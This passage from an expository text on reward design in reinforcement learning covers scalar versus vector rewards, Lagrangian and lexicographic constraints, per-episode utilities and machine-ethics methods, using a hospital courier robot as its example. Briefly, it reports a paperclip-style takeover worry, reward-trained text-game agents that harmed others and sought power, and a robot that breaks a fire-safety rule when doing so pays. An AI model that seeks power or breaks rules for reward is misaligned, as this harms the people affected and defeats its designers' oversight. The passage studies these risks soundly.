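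They also describe an even stricter condition, under which only the start and end states matter. The value of a history is then the difference between the potentials of those two states, the same form as Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards without discounting. That would suit a robot courier whose designer only cares where the medicine ends up, but it gives no weight to anyone the robot wakes on the way, unless the final state records it.

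Bowling and colleagues do not claim that every sensible goal meets the conditions. Psychologists have found many departures from them in human choices, but Bowling and colleagues argue that a person's behaviour is different from the goal they are pursuing. That is a fair answer when someone has made a mistake, but it is less convincing when a hospital deliberately adopts a limit or an absolute priority and would keep it after hearing about the theorem.

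### When neither option is better

Completeness raises the question of whether any two values can be compared. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan discuss this using the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Their examples include comparing happiness with justice, and a walk on the beach with a breakfast. Chang observes that one thing can exceed another only in some respect. For example, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater.

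If two options are incomparable, a person prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them. Philosophers often test for the difference by slightly improving one option. Suppose the ward manager can't decide between route A, which takes 4 minutes and wakes three patients, and route C, which takes 10 minutes and wakes none. Route A then becomes half a minute quicker. If the manager had been indifferent, they should now prefer A. Many people in this position would still be undecided, so they weren't indifferent before.

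Chang also argues that such options may be comparable, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, but the comparison may matter a great deal. For example, a brilliant composer and a brilliant painter may be on a par as artists.

Incomparability and parity cause the same problem for reward design. A single reward function gives each route a number, and one number must be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. If the designer sets A and C equal, the half-minute improvement makes A strictly better than C, which is not what the manager thinks.

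Somebody has to decide where the robot goes, but deciding for one night is a smaller commitment than fixing an exchange rate between minutes and patients. A value of k also decides every other case in which the two conflict, including cases nobody has considered. Utility can still be treated mathematically without the completeness condition, and the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that does so in 1962.

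### Is reward enough?

These limits became part of a public dispute in 2021. In "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. According to a reply by Vamplew and colleagues, Silver and colleagues meant a single number. Silver and colleagues held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and cautious or risk-seeking preferences. They regarded multi-objective learning as a special case, and argued that a solution to the general problem covers its special cases. Singh and Precup also co-wrote the paper by Abel, Dabney and colleagues on what Markov rewards can't express.

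Vamplew and colleagues reply that vector rewards are more general than scalar ones. A scalar is a vector with one component, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. They point out that weighted combinations miss part of the Pareto front and can't express lexicographic priorities. An agent that sees the components separately can also learn good policies for many possible trade-offs at once, so it can switch policies almost immediately if the hospital changes how much it prioritizes sleep. An agent that has seen only the combined number lacks the information to do this.

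Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their case from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and social contact. The researchers argue that no chemical or brain region supplies one overall reward, and that even if the brain converts rewards to a common scale, the conversion depends on context. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward can give food more value to a hungry animal as long as hunger is part of the state. They also accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under evolution, but think it is more practical to design the components directly.

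Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company in order to collect more. To Vamplew and colleagues, this resembles the well-known thought experiment in which a very capable machine takes over the world to make paperclips. They would prefer an agent with several objectives, whose trade-offs people can inspect and revise, and which can defer to a person when it meets an unfamiliar conflict. This would help with a badly chosen weight but not with a value that nobody included, since designers can leave community well-being out of a vector reward as easily as out of a single number.

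The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities could emerge from maximising some reward in a rich environment, and the route B example doesn't refute their answer. But their claim about cautious preferences is about what rewards can express, and it conflicts with Skalse and Abate's result unless the state records what the agent has already collected.

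### Does remembering more of the past remove the limit?

A scalar reward can handle many of the examples if the designer adds information to the state. If the state records whether the robot has taken the first shortcut, the designer can penalise only the second. If it records the total collected so far, the designer can reward the square root of that total at the end of the episode.

This approach also solves the problem of route B. The state can include the minutes elapsed and the number of patients woken, and the reward on delivery can be 1 if the trip took at most 9 minutes and woke at most one patient, and 0 otherwise. Route B then earns 1, while A, C and any mixture of the two earn 0. Unlike the 0 and −1 reward, this one is based on the manager's reasons, so it works in other buildings too. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the theorem covers rankings that depend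 only on averages, and this reward depends on what happens in each delivery.

Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences satisfy the first four conditions, they can always be expressed by a reward that depends on the whole history. This reward is the change in the history's value when the latest step is added. Letting the reward depend on the history therefore fixes any failure of the condition on time, but not failures of the other conditions.

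Recording up to 15 minutes and up to three patients in memory makes the courier's state space 64 times as large, which is manageable. Recording everything is much harder because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent, or a limited person supplying the reward, may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the full history.

Even a history-based reward can't express goals that break independence. Suppose the hospital wants the fastest policy that wakes at most one patient on average, so the robot should take route A one night in three and route C on the others. The reward gives each route an expected value, and the mixture's value lies between the two, so it can't be higher than both. The same is true of a coin toss between two wards when the hospital values the fairness of the toss itself.

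A designer could make each episode last a year and penalise the robot if it wakes more than 365 patients. But this replaces a limit on the average with a limit on the actual number, so a robot that has woken few patients by December could then wake many that month without penalty.

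## What can be used in place of a weighted sum?

A limit of one woken patient per night can apply to the average over many nights or to every single night. The first is an expected-cost constraint, and the fastest way to meet it is the 8-minute mixture of routes A and C, which wakes three people on one night in three. The second is a per-episode limit, and the fastest way to meet it is route B. No weighted sum makes either the mixture or route B the only best choice, so a designer who wants one of them needs another method.

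### Average outcomes and single episodes

A utility function u can express both limits by turning the totals for time and sleep into one number. Suppose the utility of a delivery is minus its length in minutes if it wakes at most one patient, and −20 if it wakes more. Let G be the vector return of one episode and E the average over episodes. The designer can apply u to the average return, which gives u(E[G]), or to each episode's return before averaging, which gives E[u(G)].

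| Policy | Average minutes, patients | u(E[G]) | E[u(G)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3 | −20 | −20 |
| B | 9, 1 | −9 | −9 |
| C | 10, 0 | −10 | −10 |
| A one night in three, otherwise C | 8, 1 | −8 | −13.3 |

The mixture is best in the third column and B is best in the fourth. Hayes and colleagues call these criteria "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns". The two always give the same ranking with a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

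*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average power use and delay, so it should apply the utility to those averages. A patient goes through a treatment once and gets no benefit from a good average across other patients, so the utility should be applied to the outcome of each treatment. The paper also describes a third option, applying the utility at every step and adding up the results. This suits a car that bumps into things, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a single impact, and many light bumps don't add up to a hard one.

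For the hospital, the choice depends on who is harmed. If the patients change from night to night, keeping quiet on Tuesday doesn't help a patient the robot woke on Monday.

### A price that adjusts itself

The standard method for an expected-cost constraint uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda). The agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each round of training the algorithm updates λ:

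λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − limit)).

Here η (eta) is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price, which rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall when the cost is safely below it.

For the courier, the cost is the number of patients woken and the limit is 1. Let η be 0.1 and start λ at zero. The robot takes route A and wakes three patients, so λ rises by 0.2 per round. Once λ passes 2, the robot switches to route C and wakes nobody, so λ falls by 0.1 per round until A is better again. Each rise offsets two falls, so over many rounds the robot takes A a third of the time and wakes an average of one patient per round, which meets the limit. The algorithm finds the exchange rate of 2 minutes per patient, so nobody has to specify it.

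The constrained robot would find a different rate in another building. Suppose the quick route there wakes only one patient, and sparing that patient requires a 90-minute detour. A robot with a fixed weight of 200 takes the detour. For the constrained robot, the quick route already meets the limit, so λ stays at zero and the robot takes that route.

The example also shows the method's main weakness. The average over all the rounds is right, but in each round the robot takes either A or C, and if training stops in the wrong round it will wake three people every night. A neural network's policy changes more gradually and can settle on a mixture, but it can also swing back and forth. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that such swings make agents break the limit during training. The usual update adds up past excesses,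 so λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, by which time λ may be far too high. They add two terms to the update, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing.

The step size for λ also matters. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, a high step size causes large oscillations and a low one slows learning. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that contains both earlier updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state its own multiplier. It warns that a network that predicts these multipliers can make the oscillation worse and penalise safe places near dangerous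 ones.

However, even a perfectly stable multiplier controls only the average. The agent still maximises a weighted sum at every moment, with a weight set by the algorithm.

### Priorities and thresholds

With a lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the values instead of pricing them. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for learning under such an ordering. The agent keeps a separate estimate of the return for each value. In each state it then

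1. finds the action with the best estimate for the first value,
2. discards every action that falls short of it by more than a small tolerance,
3. repeats this with the second value among the remaining actions, and so on, and
4. picks at random among whatever is left.

The learning rule needs the same restriction. When the agent estimates how well it can do on the time objective from the next state onwards, it considers only actions that are good enough on the sleep objective.

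Where the courier chooses its route, the estimates for sleep are −3 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. With a small tolerance, only C remains. With a tolerance of 1 for sleep, B also remains and is chosen because it is faster. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. The designer can't know that difference in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the loss on the first value is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. This guarantee is weak because the agent can give up a little of that value in every state. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 patients allows a loss of up to 10.

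Their second method uses Lagrange multipliers. The agent improves the first value as far as it can, and the algorithm records the level it reached. The agent then improves the second value under the constraint that the first stays close to that level. Training finds this limit, whereas an ordinary constraint requires the designer to name it, which is difficult if nobody knows how safe the robot can be in a given building.

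Skalse and colleagues compared both methods with constrained methods on three simulated tasks. In a large grid with unsafe squares, the agent that discards actions was the safest but never earned any reward. The multiplier versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most. In the third task, driving a car across a busy junction, every method crashed about as often as an agent that acts at random. The lexicographic agents still got better at reaching their destination, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully, but a designer whose first priority was avoiding crashes may well not want to deploy such a car.

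A thresholded ordering relaxes the priority by clipping each value except the last at a level beyond which the designer no longer cares (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*). With a threshold of one woken patient, routes B and C count as equal on sleep, and B is preferred because it is faster. The designer can also set a slack, which is relative to the best achievable result. For example, "in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest possible time" is a slack.

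Although thresholds are easy to state, it is hard to learn a policy from them. Tercan and Prabhu show that the obvious method, clipping the estimated returns at their thresholds and then choosing actions by priority, can fail on an ordinary task in which reaching the goal takes priority over avoiding bad places on the way. Suppose the courier robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery, the threshold is 1 and γ is 0.9. Only the action that completes the delivery has a value of 1. One step earlier, the best possible value is 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the robot chooses actions only for the delivery and ignores the sleeping patients. Without discounting, every action that leaves a later delivery possible has a value of 1. The robot then chooses the quietest of these actions, so it may stand still forever and never make the delivery.

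Earlier work by Vamplew and co-workers found another failure when the priority concerns harm done during the task. The estimates cover only the future, so a robot that has already woken one patient may treat waking one more as acceptable, and then another.

Tercan and Prabhu's own method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important value that is still below its threshold, and allows only changes that should not worsen the more important ones. On two tiny mazes where the older method fails, 7 of 10 training runs on one and 4 of 10 on the other produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes.

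### Protecting the value that does worst

A maximin rule can select a route that no weighted sum selects, but the designer still has to decide how sleep compares to time. If a woken patient counts as 5 minutes, the worse components of the courier's routes A, B and C are −15, −9 and −10, so the rule selects B. Any rate between 3 and 10 minutes per patient gives the same result. The choice of route also depends on whether the designer applies the rule to single episodes or to average outcomes. On average outcomes, a robot that takes A just under half the time and C otherwise scores about −7.1, which beats B.

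Maximin is awkward to train with because only the worst component counts at any moment, and which one that is can change abruptly. A common remedy is to replace the minimum of the components J₁, J₂, … with a softened version:

−(1/α) × log(e^(−αJ₁) + e^(−αJ₂) + …).

When the number α (alpha) is very large, the result is practically the minimum, and as α approaches zero, the rule ranks policies by their plain average.

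To improve this quantity, the algorithm takes a small step to increase a weighted sum, then recomputes the weights so that components that are doing badly count for more. If a robot makes 0.7 deliveries a night to one ward and 0.3 to another, the second ward gets 60% of the weight in the next step with α = 1, and 98% with α = 10. The weights become more equal as the delivery rates do. Skalse and Abate point out that the same approach should work for any smooth function of the expected returns, so one algorithm could serve many rules, although all of them would apply to average outcomes.

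### Training on each episode's own total

Standard algorithms cannot maximise E[u(G)] directly. They learn by splitting a return into the reward just received and the return still to come, but as Hayes and colleagues explain, a non-linear utility doesn't split this way. For example, whether waking another patient matters depends on how many the robot has already woken.

Researchers solve this in two steps. First, they add the running totals to what the agent observes. Then they make each step's reward the change in utility that the step causes:

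reward at step t = u(totals after step t) − u(totals before step t).

The earlier utility is −20 for a delivery that wakes more than one patient. Suppose that on route A the robot wakes one patient in each of its last three minutes.

| Minute | Total minutes, patients | Utility so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | −20 | −18 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | −20 | 0 |

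The rewards add up to −20, the utility of the whole delivery, because the intermediate values cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. Unlike in shaping, the final utility remains in the sum, because it is what the agent is meant to maximize.

The example also shows a flaw in this utility. Because the delivery already counts as a failure, neither the third patient nor further delay lowers the utility. A designer should therefore add a penalty for every patient beyond the limit.

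*Saute RL* (2022) applies a similar idea to hard limits by adding the remaining safety budget to the state. These are its results on Car Goal, a simulated driving task:

| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' update | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
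| Saute | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The improved Lagrangian update had a lower mean cost than the plain one but a worse extreme. Saute earned slightly less reward, but at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost. The remaining episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22, because the overall mean was 0.22, so the limit did not hold in every episode. The method's own designers reported these figures, which were measured during training.

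### Four methods in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared average and per-episode methods on moral limits. They used Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources and tries to survive, and defined three dilemmas where a violation earns extra score:

- In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless creature for food, although the agent could farm instead.
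- In Sustainability, it is each unit of wood beyond 8 per episode.
- In Proportional Force, it is killing a hostile creature that was more than 5 tiles away.

They trained agents in four ways. One group received a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, and in some versions the episode also ended after one or four violations. A second group used weighted sums with five different weights, and a third used a Lagrange multiplier with average limits from 0.5 to 4 violations. The fourth maximised a per-episode utility:

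u = σ(12 × (k + 0.5 − v)) × R − ρv.

R is the game score, v is the number of violations, k is the number tolerated, and ρ is the penalty per violation. The function σ is a gate that is close to 1 when v is at most k and close to 0 when v is larger. With k = 1, ρ = 1 and R = 34, one violation gives a utility of about 32.9, and two give about −1.9.

The study took 183 training runs, with three random seeds per setting. Singh and colleagues then tested all agents in the same environment, without penalties, for about 2,400 episodes per setting.

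On averages, the four methods shared one frontier of score against violations. An unconstrained agent scored about 37, and bringing violations close to zero cost every method 5 to 6 points. This is what theory predicts, since some weighted sum can reach any point on a frontier of averages. The differences appeared in single episodes of No Killing:

| Method | Mean score | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth |
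|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, k = 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison that makes the weighted sum look much worse is uneven, because its score is about a point higher and, on a shared frontier, a higher score comes with more violations. Its average violation rate was nearly twice that of the other two. A weighted sum that scored 32.9 had a worst-tenth mean of only 1.18. The comparison with the Lagrangian agent is fairer and shows a real but small advantage, though that agent was not required to stay within one violation in every episode either.

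Singh and colleagues also checked whether the running totals alone explain the result. They gave the totals to agents trained on a weighted sum, and these agents behaved much like other weighted-sum agents.

On Sustainability, at a score of about 34.5, the per-episode agents had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agents in 55%. In the worst tenth of episodes, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations respectively. The two figures for the per-episode agents are hard to reconcile, because if a tenth of all episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth should average at least 2. They could both be right if they are averages over very different runs, and one Sustainability run did collapse. The penalty for a violation was almost as large as the benefit, so the agents had little reason to use their allowance.

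Singh and colleagues also replaced the written utility with a neural network. They labelled pairs of episodes using their own rule and trained the network to reproduce the labels. In Proportional Force, none of the example episodes had more than one violation, and at high scores the network rated episodes with three violations above episodes with one. Agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points and were no safer. A learned utility can't be trusted to judge harms that are missing from its training examples.

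These results come from one game, with three seeds per setting, in a paper still under review. The rewards telescope exactly only when there is no discounting, and Singh and colleagues estimate that their discount factor of 0.99 shifted scores by up to 3 or 4 points, which is more than most of the score differences between the methods.

### Objections

Under strict priorities, a tiny difference in the top-ranked value can outweigh any difference in the others. Suppose route C wakes someone one night in a thousand, and another route takes 100 minutes but never wakes anyone. If sleep ranks first, the robot takes the longer route every night, which adds up to 1,500 hours of delay for each patient it avoids waking. Almost every action carries some tiny risk, so an agent that puts safety strictly first may end up doing nothing useful, like the safest agent in Skalse and colleagues' grid. The usual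 fix is to add a threshold or a tolerance, which works but requires the designer to choose a number again.

Critics can call the limit on woken patients arbitrary, since it decides the route as much as a weight would. A limit of zero selects route C, one selects B and three selects A. The advantage of a limit is that a ward manager can say how many woken patients are too many, and anyone can count them. The sudden drop at the limit is harder to defend, because if waking one patient is acceptable, waking a second is hardly a disaster. A more gradual gate removes the drop, but near the limit the robot then trades patients' sleep against time at a rate set by the gate's shape.

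Tracking the past also makes learning harder. A neural network needs only a few extra inputs instead of a much larger table of states, and Singh and colleagues' agents reached the same frontier with those inputs. But the network still has to learn how the best action changes as the totals grow. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) reports that a per-episode utility added significant complexity, and its method has to learn a distribution of returns instead of an average.

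The effect of a per-episode limit also depends on what counts as an episode. If each delivery is an episode and the robot makes six a night, a limit of one waking per delivery lets it wake six people, or possibly the same person six times. Mertens and colleagues argue that harm often builds up over several timescales at once. In their example, employees share jobs that expose them to a toxic substance, which can injure them through one large dose, a month's total or years of exposure.

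They trained schedules for each timescale separately and then for all three together. The schedule based on monthly totals rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly threshold. The schedule based on long-run averages protected two workers and left the least experienced with the worst exposure, and the combined schedule did so even more. The utility probably explains much of this, because it adds up the three workers' results and each worker's curve flattens out at high doses. Further exposure for someone already far over the limit therefore barely lowers the total. Judging every episode separately prevents good nights from offsetting bad ones, but the utility can still trade one worker's safety for another's.

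## Can moral requirements be written as rewards?

A ward manager can count woken patients, but a requirement such as "keep your promises" or "help people in need" has no obvious unit of measurement. Even so, machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, has increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, according to the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024). *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) splits the problem into two steps. The designer must first express ethical knowledge as rewards, then combine them with the task's own rewards so that the agent behaves ethically.

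### When the right values are hidden

The designer may not know the right values at the start. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) assumes that one correct ethical utility function exists but that the agent can't observe it, and treats the function as a hidden part of the state. The agent begins with a probability for each candidate function and can learn more, for example by asking a person.

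In their first example, the deliberately absurd Cake or Death, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is right, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right, and a wrong choice is worth 0. Baking without asking has an expected value of 0.5, and killing without asking has an expected value of 1.5. Asking first and then doing the right thing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

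But if the penalty for asking were more than 0.5, the best policy would be to kill three people without asking, because the example has no penalty for a wrongful killing. If that penalty were 100, killing without asking would be worth 1.5 − 50 = −48.5. Uncertainty makes the agent careful only if the designer has specified how bad a mistake would be.

The second example is more realistic. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a burning room, and the robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. The short route earns 10 but has a 70% chance of destroying the robot, with a penalty of 5 if the object matters more and 20 if the robot does. The long route earns 6 but has a 5% chance of losing the object, with a penalty of 10. If these rewards add up, the long route is worth 5.2 on average, and the short route is worth 6.5 if the object matters more and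 −4 if the robot does. Asking the person carries a penalty of 0.5. If both preferences are equally likely, asking first is worth 5.35, slightly more than taking the long route without asking. Abel and colleagues give 5.7 for the long route, which seems to leave out the penalty for losing the object. At 5.7, the robot would do slightly better not to ask.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine such proposals using the branch of philosophy that studies what notions such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across ethical theories. They approve of the single ethical utility function because it gives the word "moral" a definite meaning in the model, but they object that killing three people is the right act in one of the two states of Cake or Death. Abel and colleagues could answer that any list of candidates would do for an illustration,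 but in a real application the agent can only learn values that somebody put on the list.

### Learning from ordinary conduct

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to avoid the list. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. The designer writes a reward for the task alone and uses records of human behaviour to estimate how likely people are to take each action in each state. The agent then gets a penalty for actions that people hardly ever take but it takes more often, and a bonus for actions that people usually take but it takes less often. The size of both depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from people's. Unlike potential-based shaping, these additions are meant to change which policy is best.

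In one test, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid to fetch milk, with a reward of 20 for the milk and −1 per step. Sixteen babies are on the grid, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's cell comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. The task reward doesn't account for the babies, and under it 48,620 paths are equally good. With the extra rewards, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than the people in the data did, and it learned the task about as quickly as it did without those rewards.

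However, Wu and Lin simulated the people with a random walk that followed two rules, about quiet and crying babies, 95% of the time. The test shows that the method can recover rules from clean data, but not that records of real people contain the right rules. If all the porters in a hospital take the noisy corridor, the method will give the courier a bonus for taking it too.

The designer still has to choose a weight for the divergence penalty. Suppose people take the noisy corridor 1% of the time and the robot always takes it. The divergence is then ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. With a weight of 1, the penalty is too small to offset the six minutes that route A saves over route C, so the robot keeps waking patients.

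### A weight that is large enough

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists under certain conditions. Their ethical reward has two parts, penalties for violating norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on either part, and ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward among ethical policies. The theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, then for some weight w, every policy that maximises

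task reward + w × ethical reward

is ethical-optimal.

The theorem holds because a large enough w makes the ethical loss from an unethical policy outweigh any task reward it gains over an ethical-optimal policy. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the designer can use the largest weight that any of these comparisons requires. For the courier, if waking patients is the only ethical concern, route C is ethical, and any w above 2 makes it the best route. No finite weight ranks every mixture of routes the way a strict priority on sleep would, but the theorem only concerns the best policies.

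A second version of the paper, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), outlines an algorithm for finding the weight. The algorithm computes policies optimal for some weighting, picks out the ethical-optimal ones, and uses them to find a weight under which every other policy scores lower.

The theorem requires that an ethical policy exist, which is a strong condition. Suppose the robot can help a patient who has fallen only by going through a ward and waking someone. Then no policy is best on both norms and praiseworthy acts, so the theorem doesn't apply. However, a policy can count as ethical simply because no available policy is better. If route C is closed, route B becomes ethical because no remaining route wakes fewer people.

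The weight can also be very large. If a route saves 90 minutes and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking a patient, ruling it out requires a weight above 90,000. A weight that is correct for the environment the designer analysed may be too small after a new wing is built.

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several ranked values. They train an agent on safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own task), and its behaviour depends on how the designer ranks the three. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate components because they leave room for different moral considerations, but object to a fixed ranking, since which consideration matters more usually depends on the situation. They also think it odd to count achievement as a moral value. If achievement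 ranks above comfort, the agent will sometimes put its task before a moral concern.

### Several moral theories at once

People also disagree about which moral theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence, the probability that it is right. The credences add up to 1 and might come from the designer or a survey. Each theory has its own reward function. A utilitarian one counts all harm, while a deontological one, based on duties, might count only harm that the agent causes.

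A designer can combine moral theories by multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results, but the sum depends on the units. If the designer expresses one theory's rewards in thousandths of the original unit, its rewards become a thousand times larger and dominate the sum, even though the theory hasn't changed. Nobody knows how many units of broken duty equal one unit of suffering, and some philosophers think the two can't be compared.

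Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a rule that makes a theory's influence depend on its credence, not on its units. They test two voting schemes on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In the double trolley problem, the agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track where it hits two people, or push a large man in front of it. With ten people on the main track, the rewards are as follows.

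| Action | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

The votes in the table illustrate variance voting. For each theory, the designer subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, so the units cancel. Switching tracks ranks first under neither theory but is acceptable under both. It wins at equal credences and, in this single decision, at any utilitarian credence between about 0.23 and 0.88. Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations the agent meets, so their thresholds differ, but their trained agents also chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

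The other scheme, Nash voting, trains a separate sub-agent for each theory. Each sub-agent has the same budget for votes for or against actions, and the algorithm multiplies the votes by the credences. In the double trolley problem, each sub-agent learns to spend its whole budget on the action its theory ranks highest. The theory with the higher credence therefore determines the action, even at 51 to 49, and the agents practically never choose the compromise.

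Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option both theories reject can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can switch the trolley to a track with one person, at a reward of −1 under both theories, or let it hit ten people, at −10 for the utilitarian and 0 for the deontologist. For a single decision, the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Now add a "doomsday" button with rewards of −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. The button spreads out the utilitarian rewards so much that the gap between 1 and 10 deaths hardly counts, and the agent switches only if that credence is above about 0.77. In the experiments, too, adding the button often changed the choice from switching to doing nothing, although the agent never pressed it.

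Ecoffet and Lehman connect these flaws to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no reasonable deterministic voting rule has every desirable property. They also show that once the spreads stabilize, their variance-voting algorithm learns as if from a single weighted sum, with each weight equal to the credence divided by the spread. The algorithm is therefore a principled way to choose weights, but it has the limits of a weighted sum. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open the possibility that a common scale exists but is hard to find, in which case experts might help estimate it.

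### Points and harm in text games

These experiments used tiny environments. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues built a much larger test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. In each scene, the player picks an action from a list, and earns points for reaching goals in the story. A language model labelled the scenes for ethical violations, harm to others and the pursuit of power.

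An agent trained to collect points behaved worse in all three respects than one that chose at random. Pan and colleagues reduced the harm by steering the trained agent away from actions that a language model judged immoral, and by telling agents based on language models to behave ethically. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically but concluded that agents can be both competent and moral. The size of this tension is partly due to the games, whose writers may reward scheming because it makes a good story. The Craftax agents also had to give up some of their score to avoid violations.

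### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose the courier robot can save time by propping open a fire door. Doing so incurs a one-off penalty of 10, but the open door earns the robot 0.1 per step. Without discounting, the robot gains 20 and loses 10 over a night of 200 steps, so it props the door open. On any night shorter than 100 steps, it would leave the door shut. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the gain over 200 steps is only about 8.7, so the robot follows the rule, but with γ = 0.999 the gain is about 18 and it breaks the rule. Whether the robot follows the rule therefore depends on the length of its shift and the discount factor, which have nothing to do with fire safety.

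Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method would raise the penalty above 20, which is enough for 200 steps. A night of 2,000 steps would need a penalty above 200, so someone has to recompute it when the task changes.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can accept that a large enough benefit outweighs the penalty. On this view, the robot should prop the door open if that does more good than harm, and the designer's mistake was to set the penalty at 10 without working out how much an open fire door adds to the risk of death. The example then shows only that harm is hard to quantify, a difficulty that hospitals and governments also face.

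Someone who believes in duties will object that a penalty still lets the agent break the rule when the reward is large enough. The designer can instead use a shield, a component that stops the agent from taking forbidden actions whatever the reward. But then the robot can't prop the door open to get a patient out of a fire, unless the designer thought of that exception. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism of rule-based methods in general, which they consider brittle in ambiguous or changing situations. Some duty-based theories are more flexible. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* presents systems that complete a task while following a separate ethical framework, and one of its frameworks uses prima facie duties, which a stronger duty can override.

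### Promises and other debts from the past

Suppose the courier reaches a junction at 2:50 a.m. On some nights it has promised a nurse that it will be on her ward by three, and on others it hasn't, but everything else is the same. Turning towards another ward breaks the promise if the courier made one and is harmless otherwise, but a Markov reward gives both turns the same number unless the state records the promise.

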